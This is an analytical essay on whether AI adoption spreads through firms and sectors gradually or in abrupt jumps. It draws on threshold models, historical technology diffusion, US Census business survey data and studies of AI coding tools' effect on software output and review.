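C_AI + λR_AI < C_human + λR_human

where C is the cost of having AI or a human do the task, R is the risk involved, and λ is how heavily the organisation weighs risk. AI's risk includes unreliability, damage to the firm's reputation and exposure to legal penalties. Suppose the task costs 100 with a human and 60 with AI, and AI's risk is 50 units higher. Only firms with λ below 0.8 use AI. If a regulator approves the system and thereby reduces the difference in risk to 10 units, every firm with λ below 4 should use it, and those with λ between 0.8 and 4 all cross the threshold on the same day.

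Approval can also release a backlog of firms ready to adopt. If a rule keeps a sector from using AI while the technology improves, repealing it lets every firm whose threshold AI has already passed adopt at once. If *a* equals the mean threshold at that point, that is half the sector, however widely the thresholds are spread. Real approvals usually cover a particular product and use, so the backlog they release would be smaller.

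### What spreads firms out

Integration costs vary between firms that do the same kind of work. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) studied how businesses use Claude through Anthropic's programming interface, which lets a firm's own software send work to the model. It found that complex uses depend on giving the model the right information, and inferred that some firms may first need to modernise their data and reorganise, at considerable cost. An insurer with all its claims in one database could start sooner than one whose claims are partly on paper, even if AI handled claims equally well for both.

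The need for skills can also delay adoption. Will Larson, quoted in Willison (2026), says successful adoption requires knowledge of the problem, experience with AI tools and the ability to solve ordinary IT issues. In a young company, one or two people may have all of these skills. A large company usually needs three departments to work together, which Larson calls "objectively hard". Large firms reach their thresholds earlier because they can spread fixed costs over more work, as Lashkari and colleagues argue, but they may then take longer to act. If so, small firms could catch up with large ones, and adoption across the sector would look more synchronised than the decisions behind it.

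Firms also differ in how much they worry about mistakes. According to the Fortune commentary *AI adoption at scale is hard* (2025), AI use tends to stall where accountability is unclear and individual users must decide when to trust it. Banerjee and Singh point out that an employer can hold an employee responsible but can't punish an AI system. In their condition for using AI, a cautious firm has a higher λ than a relaxed one, so two firms with identical costs can adopt AI years apart.

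Procurement adds delays that have little to do with AI. If all firms in a sector sign three-year software contracts at different times, only about a third of the contracts come up for renewal each year. Suppliers may also lack enough people to install their products. Narayanan and Kapoor note that OpenAI sends engineers to work with customers such as the machinery maker John Deere. If a supplier's engineers could set up 50 firms a quarter, they would need five years to set up a sector of 1,000 firms, even if every firm ordered on the first day.

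### A prediction of abrupt transitions

Banerjee and Singh predict that "workforce composition changes not gradually but via discrete jumps." They derived this mathematically from their model and did not observe it in firms. The model's total cost is a weighted average of the costs of the available workers and AI systems, so it is lowest when the cheapest one does the entire task. When AI becomes slightly cheaper than the employee, the best allocation switches from all human to all AI.

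The result depends on those linear costs. Banerjee and Singh acknowledge that with nonlinear costs or additional constraints, the best allocation can shift gradually, as in the earlier case of a firm that automates only part of a task. The model also describes what an organisation should do to minimise its costs and does not predict what organisations will do. Its finding that automation is irreversible assumes negligible switching costs, which would be unusual in a large firm.

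An extension of the model lets workers and AI developers respond. Both have the strongest incentive to improve when the costs of human and AI work are close, so employees may retrain, or employers may redesign their jobs, just as AI is about to become cheaper. That could move a firm's threshold after the firm seemed close to reaching it. Even if the model correctly predicts an abrupt switch, the prediction applies to one task in one organisation, and the sector's path still depends on F.

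### Would more capable AI be easier to install?

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) argues that sufficiently capable AI could remove most of the work of integration. He describes a "drop-in remote worker", an AI agent that would join a company much as a new employee does, learn about the company, message colleagues, use their software and complete projects that would take a person weeks. At the time, chatbots had limited tools and mostly handled short tasks. He expected developers to enable them to work on a problem for longer, know the firm and make full use of a computer, and thought that by 2027 the result would resemble a coworker.

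Aschenbrenner argues that the increase in economic value from AI "could be somewhat discontinuous". AI systems less capable than the drop-in worker are useful, but firms have to change workflows and build infrastructure to use them. If AI improves faster than firms can do this, much of the value of the earlier systems will still be unused when the drop-in worker arrives. Firms can then skip the remaining work and get most of the gains at once.

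In the threshold model, such a system would narrow the spread of thresholds and shorten delays, because firms with messy data and outdated software could adopt it almost as easily as the rest. Firms that expected it might also wait, which would make the jump larger. Suppose integrating a present system costs 100 and saves 60 a year, and a system available in a year will save just as much but cost only 10 to install. Over three years, a firm that integrates now gains 180 - 100 = 80, while a firm that waits gains 120 - 10 = 110. Low adoption today would then be a sign of a coming rush, although it would look the same as if firms had no interest in adopting.

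Aschenbrenner's claim covers work that people can do remotely, and he allows that regulation or social choices could slow AI in medicine and law. His comparison with a new employee also leaves out the existing contracts, managers and rules about responsibility that partly explain why a firm can take on an employee quickly. A drop-in AI worker could use the employee's software on its first day, but the firm would still have to decide who is responsible for its mistakes and which decisions it may make.

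Narayanan and Kapoor think better AI won't overcome the barriers to its diffusion. They divide the path from research to economic effects into four stages: new capabilities, products that use them, early adoption, and the adaptation of organisations and laws. In an example from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, creating a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool with it is innovation, and persuading large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Faster progress at the beginning does little to speed up the later stages, which depend on people learning, organisations restructuring and legislatures changing the law.

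They accept that suppliers can now deploy a new capability almost instantly, but deny that this amounts to diffusion. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but apparently had only 200 million a year later, which suggests that the first users were mostly curious early adopters. They also cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but the share that asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

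Narayanan and Kapoor's most persuasive argument is perhaps the one about bottlenecks. Earlier software has already sped up much of the work that AI does well, so that work often no longer holds a project up. Regulation and other outside constraints may hold it up instead, and a better model doesn't remove them. If a building project spends one month on drafting and nine months waiting for a permit, instant drafting shortens it by 10%. They also cite air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks of not modernising.

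Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if AI advances rapidly, so neither a breakthrough nor a disappointing release should count for or against their thesis. Slow adoption so far doesn't settle whether they are right either. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their work, objects that effects may be gradual at first even if AI is not continuous with past technologies. Aschenbrenner's argument requires firms to make poor use of AI systems before the drop-in worker arrives.

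Aschenbrenner disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether implementation delays shrink as AI improves. They might, because AI could take over from skilled workers the job of working out how to apply a new technology, an idea Appel and colleagues credit to the economist Anton Korinek. An AI system that can sort a firm's records and write the software to connect them would reduce the work needed to integrate it, but it couldn't grant itself a permit or accept legal liability. Aschenbrenner's view therefore seems most plausible for software and office work that needs few outside approvals, and Narayanan and Kapoor's for hospitals, courts and utilities. Following the same firms through successive generations of AI would test this directly. If the time from release to routine use fell from two years to six months, and the range across firms also narrowed, a jump in the sector would become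 much more likely.

### What happened with earlier technologies

Hybrid corn took longer to spread between regions than within them. Most of Iowa's corn acreage switched within about four years, but parts of Alabama and Georgia started about twelve years later. Differences in starting dates alone can flatten the combined adoption curve. If three regions with equal acreage all have an r of 1.00 and pass their midpoints six years apart, each takes four years to go from 12% to 88% adoption, while their average takes thirteen. A national sector's curve would flatten in the same way if its firms adopted AI region by region or trade by trade.

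Factories adopted electric power even more slowly. Paul David's 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer* reports that electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical drive in US factories in 1899, although central power stations had been operating since the early 1880s. That share took roughly two more decades to reach half. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, this corresponds to an r of about 0.15, or about 27 years to rise from 12% to 88%.

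Much of the gain from electric motors came from reorganising the factory. A steam engine drove machines through long shafts and belts, so the position of the machines depended on the shaft. Giving each machine its own motor let a factory arrange them in the order of the work. A firm with a serviceable building had little reason to abandon it for this, but a firm that was putting up a new one had reason to design it around motors. The threshold for adoption therefore depended on the age of each plant, which spread adoption over decades. A bank that has just replaced its main computer system may be in a similar position to the owner of a fairly new steam-powered mill.

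In telephone switching, abrupt local changes added up to a gradual national one. When AT&T converted an exchange from operators to dial service, it did so all at once, and most of the local operator jobs disappeared. But Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation*, find that mechanising a little over half of the US telephone network took from 1920 to 1940, or about three percentage points a year. AT&T owned the exchanges and its own subsidiary made the equipment, so a common supplier wasn't enough to make the exchanges convert at around the same time. However, AT&T faced little competition that might have hurried it.

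More recently, James Bessen, Maarten Goos and colleagues looked for automation spikes in Dutch firms between 2000 and 2016 (*Automatic Reaction*, 2019). They defined a spike as a year in which a firm spent at least three times its usual share of costs on outside automation services. They compared workers at firms that had a spike with workers at firms that had one later, which was possible only because firms automated in different years. If 1,000 firms each have one spike at random within 17 years, independently of each other, about 59 have one in a typical year, and in most years the number lies between 51 and 67. The sector's total spending therefore barely changes from year to year, even though each firm's spending jumps at some point.

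None of these cases shows a sector changing within a year, which favours Narayanan and Kapoor. But the cases are a weak test of Aschenbrenner's claim, because seed, motors and switches all required physical production or installation, and even the Dutch firms bought technology that somebody had to fit to their business. Appel and colleagues argue that AI spreads faster because it runs on existing digital infrastructure and people can use it without special training. They note that electricity reached farm households more than 30 years after it reached cities. Personal computers took about 20 years to reach most US homes after the first mass-market model appeared in 1981, and the internet took around five years to reach adoption rates that AI reached in two.

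Hybrid corn arguably spread faster in Iowa than AI has in US workplaces, though Appel and colleagues call AI's adoption speed unprecedented. They cite figures showing that the share of US employees who use AI at work rose from 20% to 40% in two years. This implies an r of about 0.5 if everyone will eventually use it, or 0.7 if only 60% will, compared with about 1 for hybrid corn in Iowa. AI is easy to try, but this rough comparison of workers with acres suggests that it has not yet spread at an unprecedented speed.

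Organisations can sometimes change much faster. In the spring of 2020, offices in many countries moved to remote work within weeks. Pandemic lockdowns gave firms nearly the same deadline, and many already had the laptops and software they needed. Much of the equipment for AI is also already in place, but a new release doesn't give firms a deadline. They might eventually face one if adopters saved enough to undercut everyone else's prices.

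## What surveys of firms and workers show about adoption by sector

The Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), the Census Bureau's fortnightly survey of firms, has included questions about AI since September 2023. If AI had already spread through a whole US sector within a year, the survey should show it. Up to November 2026, reported AI use grew fairly steadily, with a speed-up in 2025 that counts as a jump under one choice of baseline. A much larger increase came from a change in the survey question.

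### How the survey works

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026) describes a sample of about 1.2 million nonfarm employers of every size, split into six panels of about 200,000. Each panel gets the questionnaire every 12 weeks for a year. The panels are staggered, so results appear every two weeks, but consecutive results come from different firms. About one in ten businesses responds, which gives roughly 20,000 responses every two weeks.

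The Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the last two weeks and whether they expect to use it in the next six months. Firms can answer that they don't know, as about 10% did in late 2025. The Bureau publishes the results by state, firm size, sector and subsector, but still calls the survey experimental.

Survey estimates of AI adoption are much less precise for a single sector than for the whole country. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organisation, gives standard errors of about 1 to 3 percentage points for sectors. If two estimates each have a standard error of 2 points, the standard error of their difference is 2.8 points, so an apparent change of five points could easily be chance. For example, *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45% of information firms said they were using AI in late March 2026, while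 the U.S. Census Bureau put the rate at 39.7% in the survey that closed on 3 May. A real fall of that size in so short a time seems unlikely.

Differences between survey panels can look like changes in adoption. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's copy of the Census figures, lists every reading for health care and social assistance since November 2025. The rate was 21.6% in the two weeks to 25 January, 18.6% in the next survey and 21.8% in the one after that. The panel with the low figure had also answered in November, when its rate was 18.1%, and when it next answered in May, its rate was again below those of the surveys on either side. The firms in that panel apparently used AI less than the others. It is therefore safer to compare a panel with its own earlier results than with neighbouring surveys, or to average six surveys so that every panel counts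 once.

### From 2023 to the autumn of 2025

Under the original wording, which covered only AI used "in producing goods or services", the national adoption rate was 3.7% in September 2023 and 10% in October 2025. Yu and colleagues report that the rate rose 2.3 percentage points in the year to October 2024 and 4.0 points in the following year, which implies a rate of about 6% in October 2024.

Whether adoption jumped in the second year depends on the baseline. At the pace of the previous twelve months, going from 6% to 10% would have taken 1.1 years. But most of the first year's growth came early. Manchester Ink Link, a New Hampshire news site, reported that the rate was already 5.4% by the end of February 2024. At the pace between February and October, the same rise would have taken a little over three years, enough to meet the lenient convention for a jump. That pace is a shaky estimate,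 however, because it rests on a change of 0.6 points. Goldschlag describes early 2025 as a change in the slope of adoption, and it looks more like growth resuming after a slow 2024 than a sudden rush.

AI use differed widely between sectors from the start. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023) reported that 13.8% of businesses in the information sector used AI in autumn 2023. In construction, the share was 1.4% in early 2024.

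Finance and insurance is the strongest candidate for a jump in a single sector. Allen reports that its adoption rate grew by 127%, or 9.3 points, in the year to September 2025, so it must have risen from about 7.3% to 16.6%. Most of the other large sectors he examined slowed in the second quarter of 2025, but finance did not. For this to count as a jump, finance must already have been at about 5.5% in September 2023, well above the national 3.7%. If it instead grew at the national pace in the year to September 2024, its rise the following year equaled just under two years' growth.

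### The change of wording in November 2025

When the Bureau widened its AI question to cover any business function in November 2025, the national adoption rate rose from about 10% to about 18%. A factory that used AI only to write advertisements could have correctly answered no in October and yes in November.

| | Old wording, autumn 2025 | New wording, end of 2025 | Difference | Relative increase |
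|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | 10% | 18% | 8 points | 80% |
| Professional services | 22.6% | 33.2% | 10.6 points | 47% |
| Finance and insurance | 16.6% | 30% | 13 points | 81% |
| Manufacturing | 4.7% | 12.2% | 7.5 points | 159% |

The old rates for individual sectors are approximate because they are calculated from the changes that Allen reports. Among the five sectors he compares, the relative increase was largest in manufacturing, where office work is least connected to the product, and smallest in professional services, where office work often is the product. A difference in the wording of the survey question would produce this pattern.

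Firms' plans are stronger evidence that the jump in reported AI use when the survey wording changed was not a real jump in adoption. In the last surveys with the old wording, about 14% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data*. If 18% were really using it by the end of the year, adoption had passed that six-month expectation within weeks. The share planning to use AI also rose to 21% at the same time. The national rate of AI use then barely moved, from 17.3% in the first survey with the new wording to 17.7% six weeks later.

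Some of the increase at the break may still be real growth. The Real-Time Population Survey, which asks workers instead of firms, recorded its strongest quarterly increase in November 2025. Separating real growth from the effect of the wording would require asking one random half of a sample the old question and the other half the new one at the same time. Without such an overlap, an analyst can let the series restart at a new level, but then can't detect a real jump in the same month. Ignoring the break is worse, because in manufacturing the step alone equals nearly two years of growth at the previous national pace, and with a year of ordinary growth added, the total would nearly count as a jump.

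The survey's wording changed again on 19 October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". The survey now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and notes that this was formerly called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). In the first results after the change, "do not know" answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, while "yes" fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Among firms that gave a definite answer, however, the share saying yes rose from 27.2% to 28.1%, so whether adoption went up or down in that fortnight depends on how we treat the firms that didn't know. The new term may well have confused respondents, but nobody has shown that it did, and a different panel was also answering.

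### Adoption by sector in 2026

The survey's question stayed the same for almost a year between the two changes of wording. The national rate averaged 17.9% over the six surveys from November 2025 to January 2026, then 18.9%, 20.8% and 23.3% over the next three twelve-week periods, the last of which ended on 4 October. Growth clearly sped up during the year, by somewhat more than it would on an S-curve with a constant r. The total rise was still not unusual, because at the pace of the year to October 2025 the last average would have been about 24%. The rate was 25.0% in the newest survey, which covers the two weeks to 1 November.

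The AI adoption rate went from 37% at the end of 2025 to 39.7% in spring 2026 in the information sector, and from 30% to 33.9% in finance. The Census Bureau found neither change statistically significant. Retail was at about 14% in the spring. Construction remained among the sectors with the lowest adoption, and manufacturing was in the lower half, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which uses national Census data.

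Health care's average rate of AI use rose from 20.7% in the first six surveys with the new wording to 25.0% in the last six before the term changed, but its lead over the national rate shrank. Comparing only the first and last of these surveys gives a much larger rise of 9.5 points in 46 weeks, from 18.1% to 27.6%. That comparison exaggerates the increase because the first figure comes from the panel that used AI least and the last is unusually high.

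None of these sectors shows a convincing adoption jump in 2026.

### Large firms, and a false alarm

The national rate counts every firm equally, so it could barely change even if adoption jumped among large firms. By Allen's figures, firms with at least 250 employees make up only 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of the workers. About 37% of these firms used AI in the spring of 2026. If the rest of these large firms adopted it overnight, the unweighted rate would rise by only 0.6 points. The employment-weighted rate would rise by about 35 points, assuming that adoption doesn't vary with size within this group.

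An analyst could look at large firms separately, but they supplied only about 2% of responses in late 2025, or some 440 per survey. If these were spread evenly over twenty sectors, each sector would have 22 firms, and an adoption rate of 40% would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Pooling several surveys reduces the error but delays the estimate.

AI could also spread widely within firms that already use it without changing the adoption rate, weighted or not. In the Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of firms that used AI did so in three or fewer of the 15 business functions on the questionnaire, most often sales and marketing.

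The small number of large firms in the sample probably contributed to a false alarm in 2025. That September, the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of BTOS data suggesting that large companies were starting to use less AI. In Willison's reconstruction, the rate for firms with at least 250 employees fell from around 14% in July to 12% in August. Two months later the survey question changed, which ended the old series before anyone could follow the decline for long. With the new wording, the rate for these firms rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% by October, so they had evidently not begun to abandon AI.

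The dip may have been partly real. With 440 answers, a rate of 13% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and averaging six surveys, as Willison does, cuts this to about 0.7. A fall of two points is more than such an error would usually produce. But weighting the answers makes the true error larger, and the chart had lines for seven sizes of firm, so people noticed the one that fell most. Large firms may really have paused, since Allen finds a slowdown in several sectors at about that time, but it was a mistake to treat a couple of months as the start of a trend.

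### Why other surveys give other numbers

Surveys of executives and workers find far more AI use than BTOS does. The Atlanta Federal Reserve's Survey of Business Uncertainty polls senior executives and supplied the US data that Yotzov and colleagues analysed. The Real-Time Population Survey covers 5,000 to 6,000 people each quarter. Gallup also polls employees, and its latest figure comes from *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026), an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa.

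| Survey | Who answers | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | Firms of all sizes | Any AI in any business function, last two weeks | 18% of firms, December 2025 |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | US executives | Any of seven kinds of AI | 78%, weighted by employment, November 2025 |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives in four countries | Current use of AI technologies | 69% of firms, November 2025 to January 2026 |
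| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers | Generative AI for their job | 41% of workers, November 2025 |
| Gallup | Employees | AI at work | 52% of employees, May 2026 |

Allen thinks that much of the gap between BTOS's 18% and the executives' 78% comes from differences in the size of the firms sampled. The Census Bureau's employment-weighted rate suggests that firm size plays a smaller role, since weighting raises the BTOS figure to 32%, which closes 14 of the 60 percentage points.

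What counts as AI seems to matter more. In the executive survey, 54% of the workforce was at firms that used large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Another 24% was at firms that used only other kinds of AI, such as machine learning or robotics. BTOS also gives machine learning as an example of AI, but respondents are more likely to remember a technology when they work through a list of seven than when they answer a single question.

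That leaves a gap of 22 points between 32% and 54%. Executives may feel some pressure to report that their firms use AI. BTOS respondents may assume that the survey covers only substantial use, because its original question did, or may not know what their colleagues are doing. There is some evidence for the last explanation. If 41% of workers use generative AI in their jobs, more than 41% must work at firms where at least one person does. Yet in the Census working paper, firms whose workers use AI for their tasks account for only 41% of employment. The two surveys cover slightly different groups of workers, but firms probably under-report what their staff do.

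The time window in a survey question makes only a modest difference to measured adoption, unless the question is about daily use. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers used generative AI at all, 35% had used it at least once in the previous week, and 12% used it daily, or about 29% of all users. Allen cites a survey by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues that found a similar share, 33%, in December 2025. Gallup found that 8% of all workers used AI daily in mid-2025.

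Surveys of workers and firms also differ on where AI use is growing fastest. In BTOS, it grew fastest in finance among Allen's five sectors in the year to September 2025. In the workers' survey, it grew fastest in manufacturing, where the share using generative AI rose by 14.5 points to about 40% in the year to November. This series began in August 2024, so that rise can't be compared with the previous year's. It would be a jump if use in manufacturing had previously been growing less than a third as fast.

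Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, use the same survey to study AI use within occupations. Since August 2025, the survey has shown each worker the ten most important tasks of their occupation and asked which they do and which they use generative AI for. They describe adoption as "widespread but shallow" because workers use AI in many occupations and tasks, but in most of these fewer than half of workers use it. These questions could reveal a sudden change in one kind of work that a sector's average would dilute, although the few thousand respondents are spread over hundreds of occupations, which leaves few in each.

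The surveys differ much less in how fast they show adoption growing than in the level they report. Assuming a ceiling of 100%, r is between 0.4 and 0.6 a year in BTOS, the Real-Time Population Survey and Gallup's figures. Yu and colleagues used a much stricter measure, based on what S&P 500 companies tell investors in annual reports, which it is illegal to falsify. The share of firms that use AI in production or have integrated it deeply into their business rose from 5% in 2022 to 21% in 2025, which gives an r of about 0.5. For detecting a jump, using the same survey throughout therefore matters more than finding the one with the right level.

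Comparing different versions of a single survey can be just as misleading. According to 24 Chasa, an October 2026 revision of Yotzov and colleagues' paper puts the share of firms using AI at 78%, nine points higher than the earlier version. But the revision covers seven countries instead of four, so we can't treat the difference as growth in adoption.

Most official figures from outside the United States are less frequent. In the UK, 12% of firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2023 and 35% did in 2026, according to official figures reported in The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* (2026). This too implies an r of nearly 0.5. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 20% of firms of that size used AI in 2025, according to WAM's *AI adoption accelerates across OECD; major gaps persist among businesses and generations* (2026). Eurostat, the EU's statistics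 office, found that about 15% of people in the EU used AI at work that year, 24 Chasa reports. Annual figures could show that adoption had jumped, but not in which quarter.

### Do firms' plans predict their use?

The BTOS question about whether firms expect to use AI in the next six months might give early warning of a jump in adoption. Comparing firms' past expectations with their later AI use shows how reliable the answers are.

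| Plans reported | Use then | Expected use | Use about six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 5.4% | 6.6% | About 6%, October 2024 |
| End of 2025 | 18% | 21% | 20.9%, May and June 2026 |
| Late April 2026 | 19.8% | 23.0% | 24.6%, early October 2026 |

Firms expected too much growth in AI use in 2024, were almost exactly right about the first half of 2026, and then expected too little. Allen adds that at the beginning of 2025 about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, which matched actual use by the end of June.

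These results are good, but a forecaster without the plans could have done about as well. Extending the S-curve at the pace of the year to October 2025 gives about 22.5% for mid-2026, which is less accurate than the plans, and about 24.5% for early October, which is more accurate.

Firms' plans predicted the change of pace much better than extending the trend in actual use would have. Goldschlag finds that the share of firms expecting to use AI began to climb in August 2024, while actual use stayed on its old trend until the beginning of 2025, when it began to rise faster. This is only one case, though, and matching totals don't prove that the firms that planned to adopt AI were the ones that did.

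Firms have planned modest increases in AI use within individual sectors. In November 2025, their plans implied that the share of firms using AI would rise over six months by about 5 or 6 percentage points in manufacturing, wholesale trade and educational services, and by about 3 points in finance and professional services. The implied rise was below ten points in every sector. In the spring of 2026, about 42% of information firms and 39% of finance firms expected to be using AI within six months. Neither share was significantly different from half a year earlier.

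A jump that begins with firms' decisions should look quite different. In the earlier example of a release that persuades most of a sector overnight, 11% of firms use AI on the first day and 30% six months later, if implementation takes up to two years in a single stage. If firms predicted their own progress correctly, 30% would immediately report that they expected to be using AI in six months, so expected use would exceed current use by 19 points before current use had risen. With two stages of implementation, the gap would still be 9 points. There would be no such warning if a software supplier switched on AI for its customers, because they would have had nothing to plan.

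## Software development as a test case

Software development is the best place to look for the kind of jump that yes-or-no surveys miss, because developers use AI heavily and leave a dated record of most of what they make. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which over 70% of developers used AI daily in 2026, compared with about 12% of all US workers in late 2025. Coding was also the largest use of Claude in August 2025, at 36% of the conversations that Appel and colleagues sampled.

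Many of these records are on GitHub, a website where developers store code and work on it together. A developer saves a set of changes as a commit, then opens a pull request, which is a request for colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the project. A repository holds a project's code, and a release is a version packaged for users.

### From code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted one of three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete, which GitHub launched in 2022, suggests code as the developer types. Agents that edit and run code under a developer's supervision spread from early 2025, and agents that complete an assigned task alone followed in May 2025.

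Developers tend to start using a new tool when they are busy, which would make even a useless tool look effective. The researchers therefore matched each adopter with a developer who never adopted the tool but was active on the same date a year earlier. They went back a year because many developers in 2025 were probably using AI without leaving a public trace. The table shows the increase in adopters' output from the 11 weeks before adoption to the period 21 to 30 weeks after it, minus the change among their matches.

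| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Repositories worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | – | 30% |

The paper's headline figures, a rise of up to 180% in coding activity and 30% in releases, match the last column. This column adds up estimates from different groups of developers, so its figures aren't the measured gains of any one group.

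These percentages also overstate the effect on total output. The 109% for supervised agents is an average of each developer's percentage change, and the least active quarter of developers gained 217% while the most active quarter gained 62%. Weighting the four groups by their number of commits before adoption gives a rise of about 70%.

Some of the gain may not come from AI. When Demirer, Musolff and Yang applied the same method to Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, they found that adopters made 23% more commits months later. They treat this figure as an upper bound on how much their method overstates AI's effect, since Docker may itself make developers more productive.

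Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* summarises three randomised trials with nearly 5,000 developers, in which an AI coding tool raised commits by 14% and completed pull requests, a later stage, by 26%. In the autocomplete column, by contrast, the gain drops sharply between commits and pull requests, which may be peculiar to public projects or to the matching method. The trials don't contradict the small effect on releases.

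### Why more code adds so little

Demirer, Musolff and Yang explain the shrinking gain with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. If the previous stage produces A times as much as before and human effort stays the same, this stage's output grows by a factor of

G = (θA^ρ + 1 - θ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ - 1)/σ

Here θ is the percentage by which output rises when the previous stage delivers 1% more. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra code can make up for limited human effort. The researchers fitted both to the autocomplete figures and got θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which gives ρ = -3.

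With these values, G can't exceed 1.59, however large A becomes. The paper counts five steps from lines of code to releases, and after all five, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only 9.5%. Autocomplete increased the number of lines to 3.3 times what it was, which already gives a 9.1% increase in releases. Even a very large jump in AI's ability to write code would hardly affect releases if AI did nothing else.

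Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, about twice the model's limit for a tool that only writes code. This fits the researchers' view that agents also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. The model is a rough guide because it fits two parameters to five numbers. It also assumes that human effort at each stage stays fixed, but a developer who spends less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it.

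### A firm that set out to double its output

He et al. studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced a target in June 2025 for engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. The data covered 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

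Reviewers accepted 85% of pull requests, down from 91%. Even with this drop, accepted changes rose to roughly 1.95 times the baseline. The company's own measure, which also counts engineers in months when they produced nothing, showed a 2.31-fold increase.

Output barely changed at the announcement. Each developer's output rose by about 12% on first using AI and kept growing, reaching 1.5 times its pre-AI level after three months and double its pre-AI level after nine. The firm's total doesn't show the initial step because developers started in different months. If four fifths of developers adopt evenly over ten months, a 12% step for each adds only about 1% a month to the total. The firm's series therefore has only a slope change, while each developer's also has a small level shift.

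It is less clear how much of the doubling AI caused. The simplest estimate of the average gain after adoption is 42%. Two methods that compare adopters only with developers who hadn't yet adopted put it at 14% and 18%, and neither figure is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use, because they attribute the steep rise of early 2026 to the passage of time. That seems plausible, but the same rise makes it hard to separate the effect of AI from the effects of anything else that changed at the firm.

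The effect of new models is hard to date because an analyst can find a "break" at almost any point in a series that is already climbing. Demirer, Musolff and Yang find that the gain among early users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, grew sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. They attribute this to better models, partly because the gain from autocomplete didn't grow in 2022, when its model stayed the same. But a study by He and colleagues tested for increases after three model releases and after an invented release in August 2025, and found as large an increase after the invented release as after the real ones.

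The firm had unlimited AI tools and many new projects, so He and colleagues regard its results as an upper bound, not an industry average.

### Review as a bottleneck

Pull requests at the firm grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The firm coped largely by having AI do the reviewing. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

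The number of accepted changes could thus double partly because accepting them had become easier. As with the change of wording in the Census survey, the series kept its name but what it measured changed. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But many defects don't lead to reversals, and poorly understood code may only cause problems years later.

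Reviewers elsewhere report the same pressure. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey in which 78% of 239 respondents had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. If an organisation keeps its old standard of review, the extra code will queue, and the amount accepted will rise much less than the amount submitted.

### The share of code that AI writes

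The company that He and colleagues studied labels the pull requests it attributes to AI. By its own count, these rose from near zero before the mandate to about 90% of all pull requests in April 2026, and their share rose fastest after November 2025. The researchers couldn't check how the company applied the label.

The share of code written by AI can rise sharply while output stays flat, because it includes AI code that replaces handwritten code as well as code that adds to it. A developer who switches from writing all their code by hand to having AI write all of it at the same speed goes from 0% to 100% without producing more.

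Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code and estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States. According to the description of the dataset they published in 2026, this increased output by only 3.6%. If we treat functions and output as the same thing, every 100 units of code became 103.6, of which AI wrote about 30, and about 26 of those replaced code that people would have written.

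### Do the totals show a break?

In public GitHub data, merged pull requests and new repositories both rose roughly linearly from 2019 to 2024. Demirer, Musolff and Yang find that both climbed above these trends from early 2025, with a larger increase in merged pull requests. They base this on a comparison of each series with its extended trend, without a formal test for a break.

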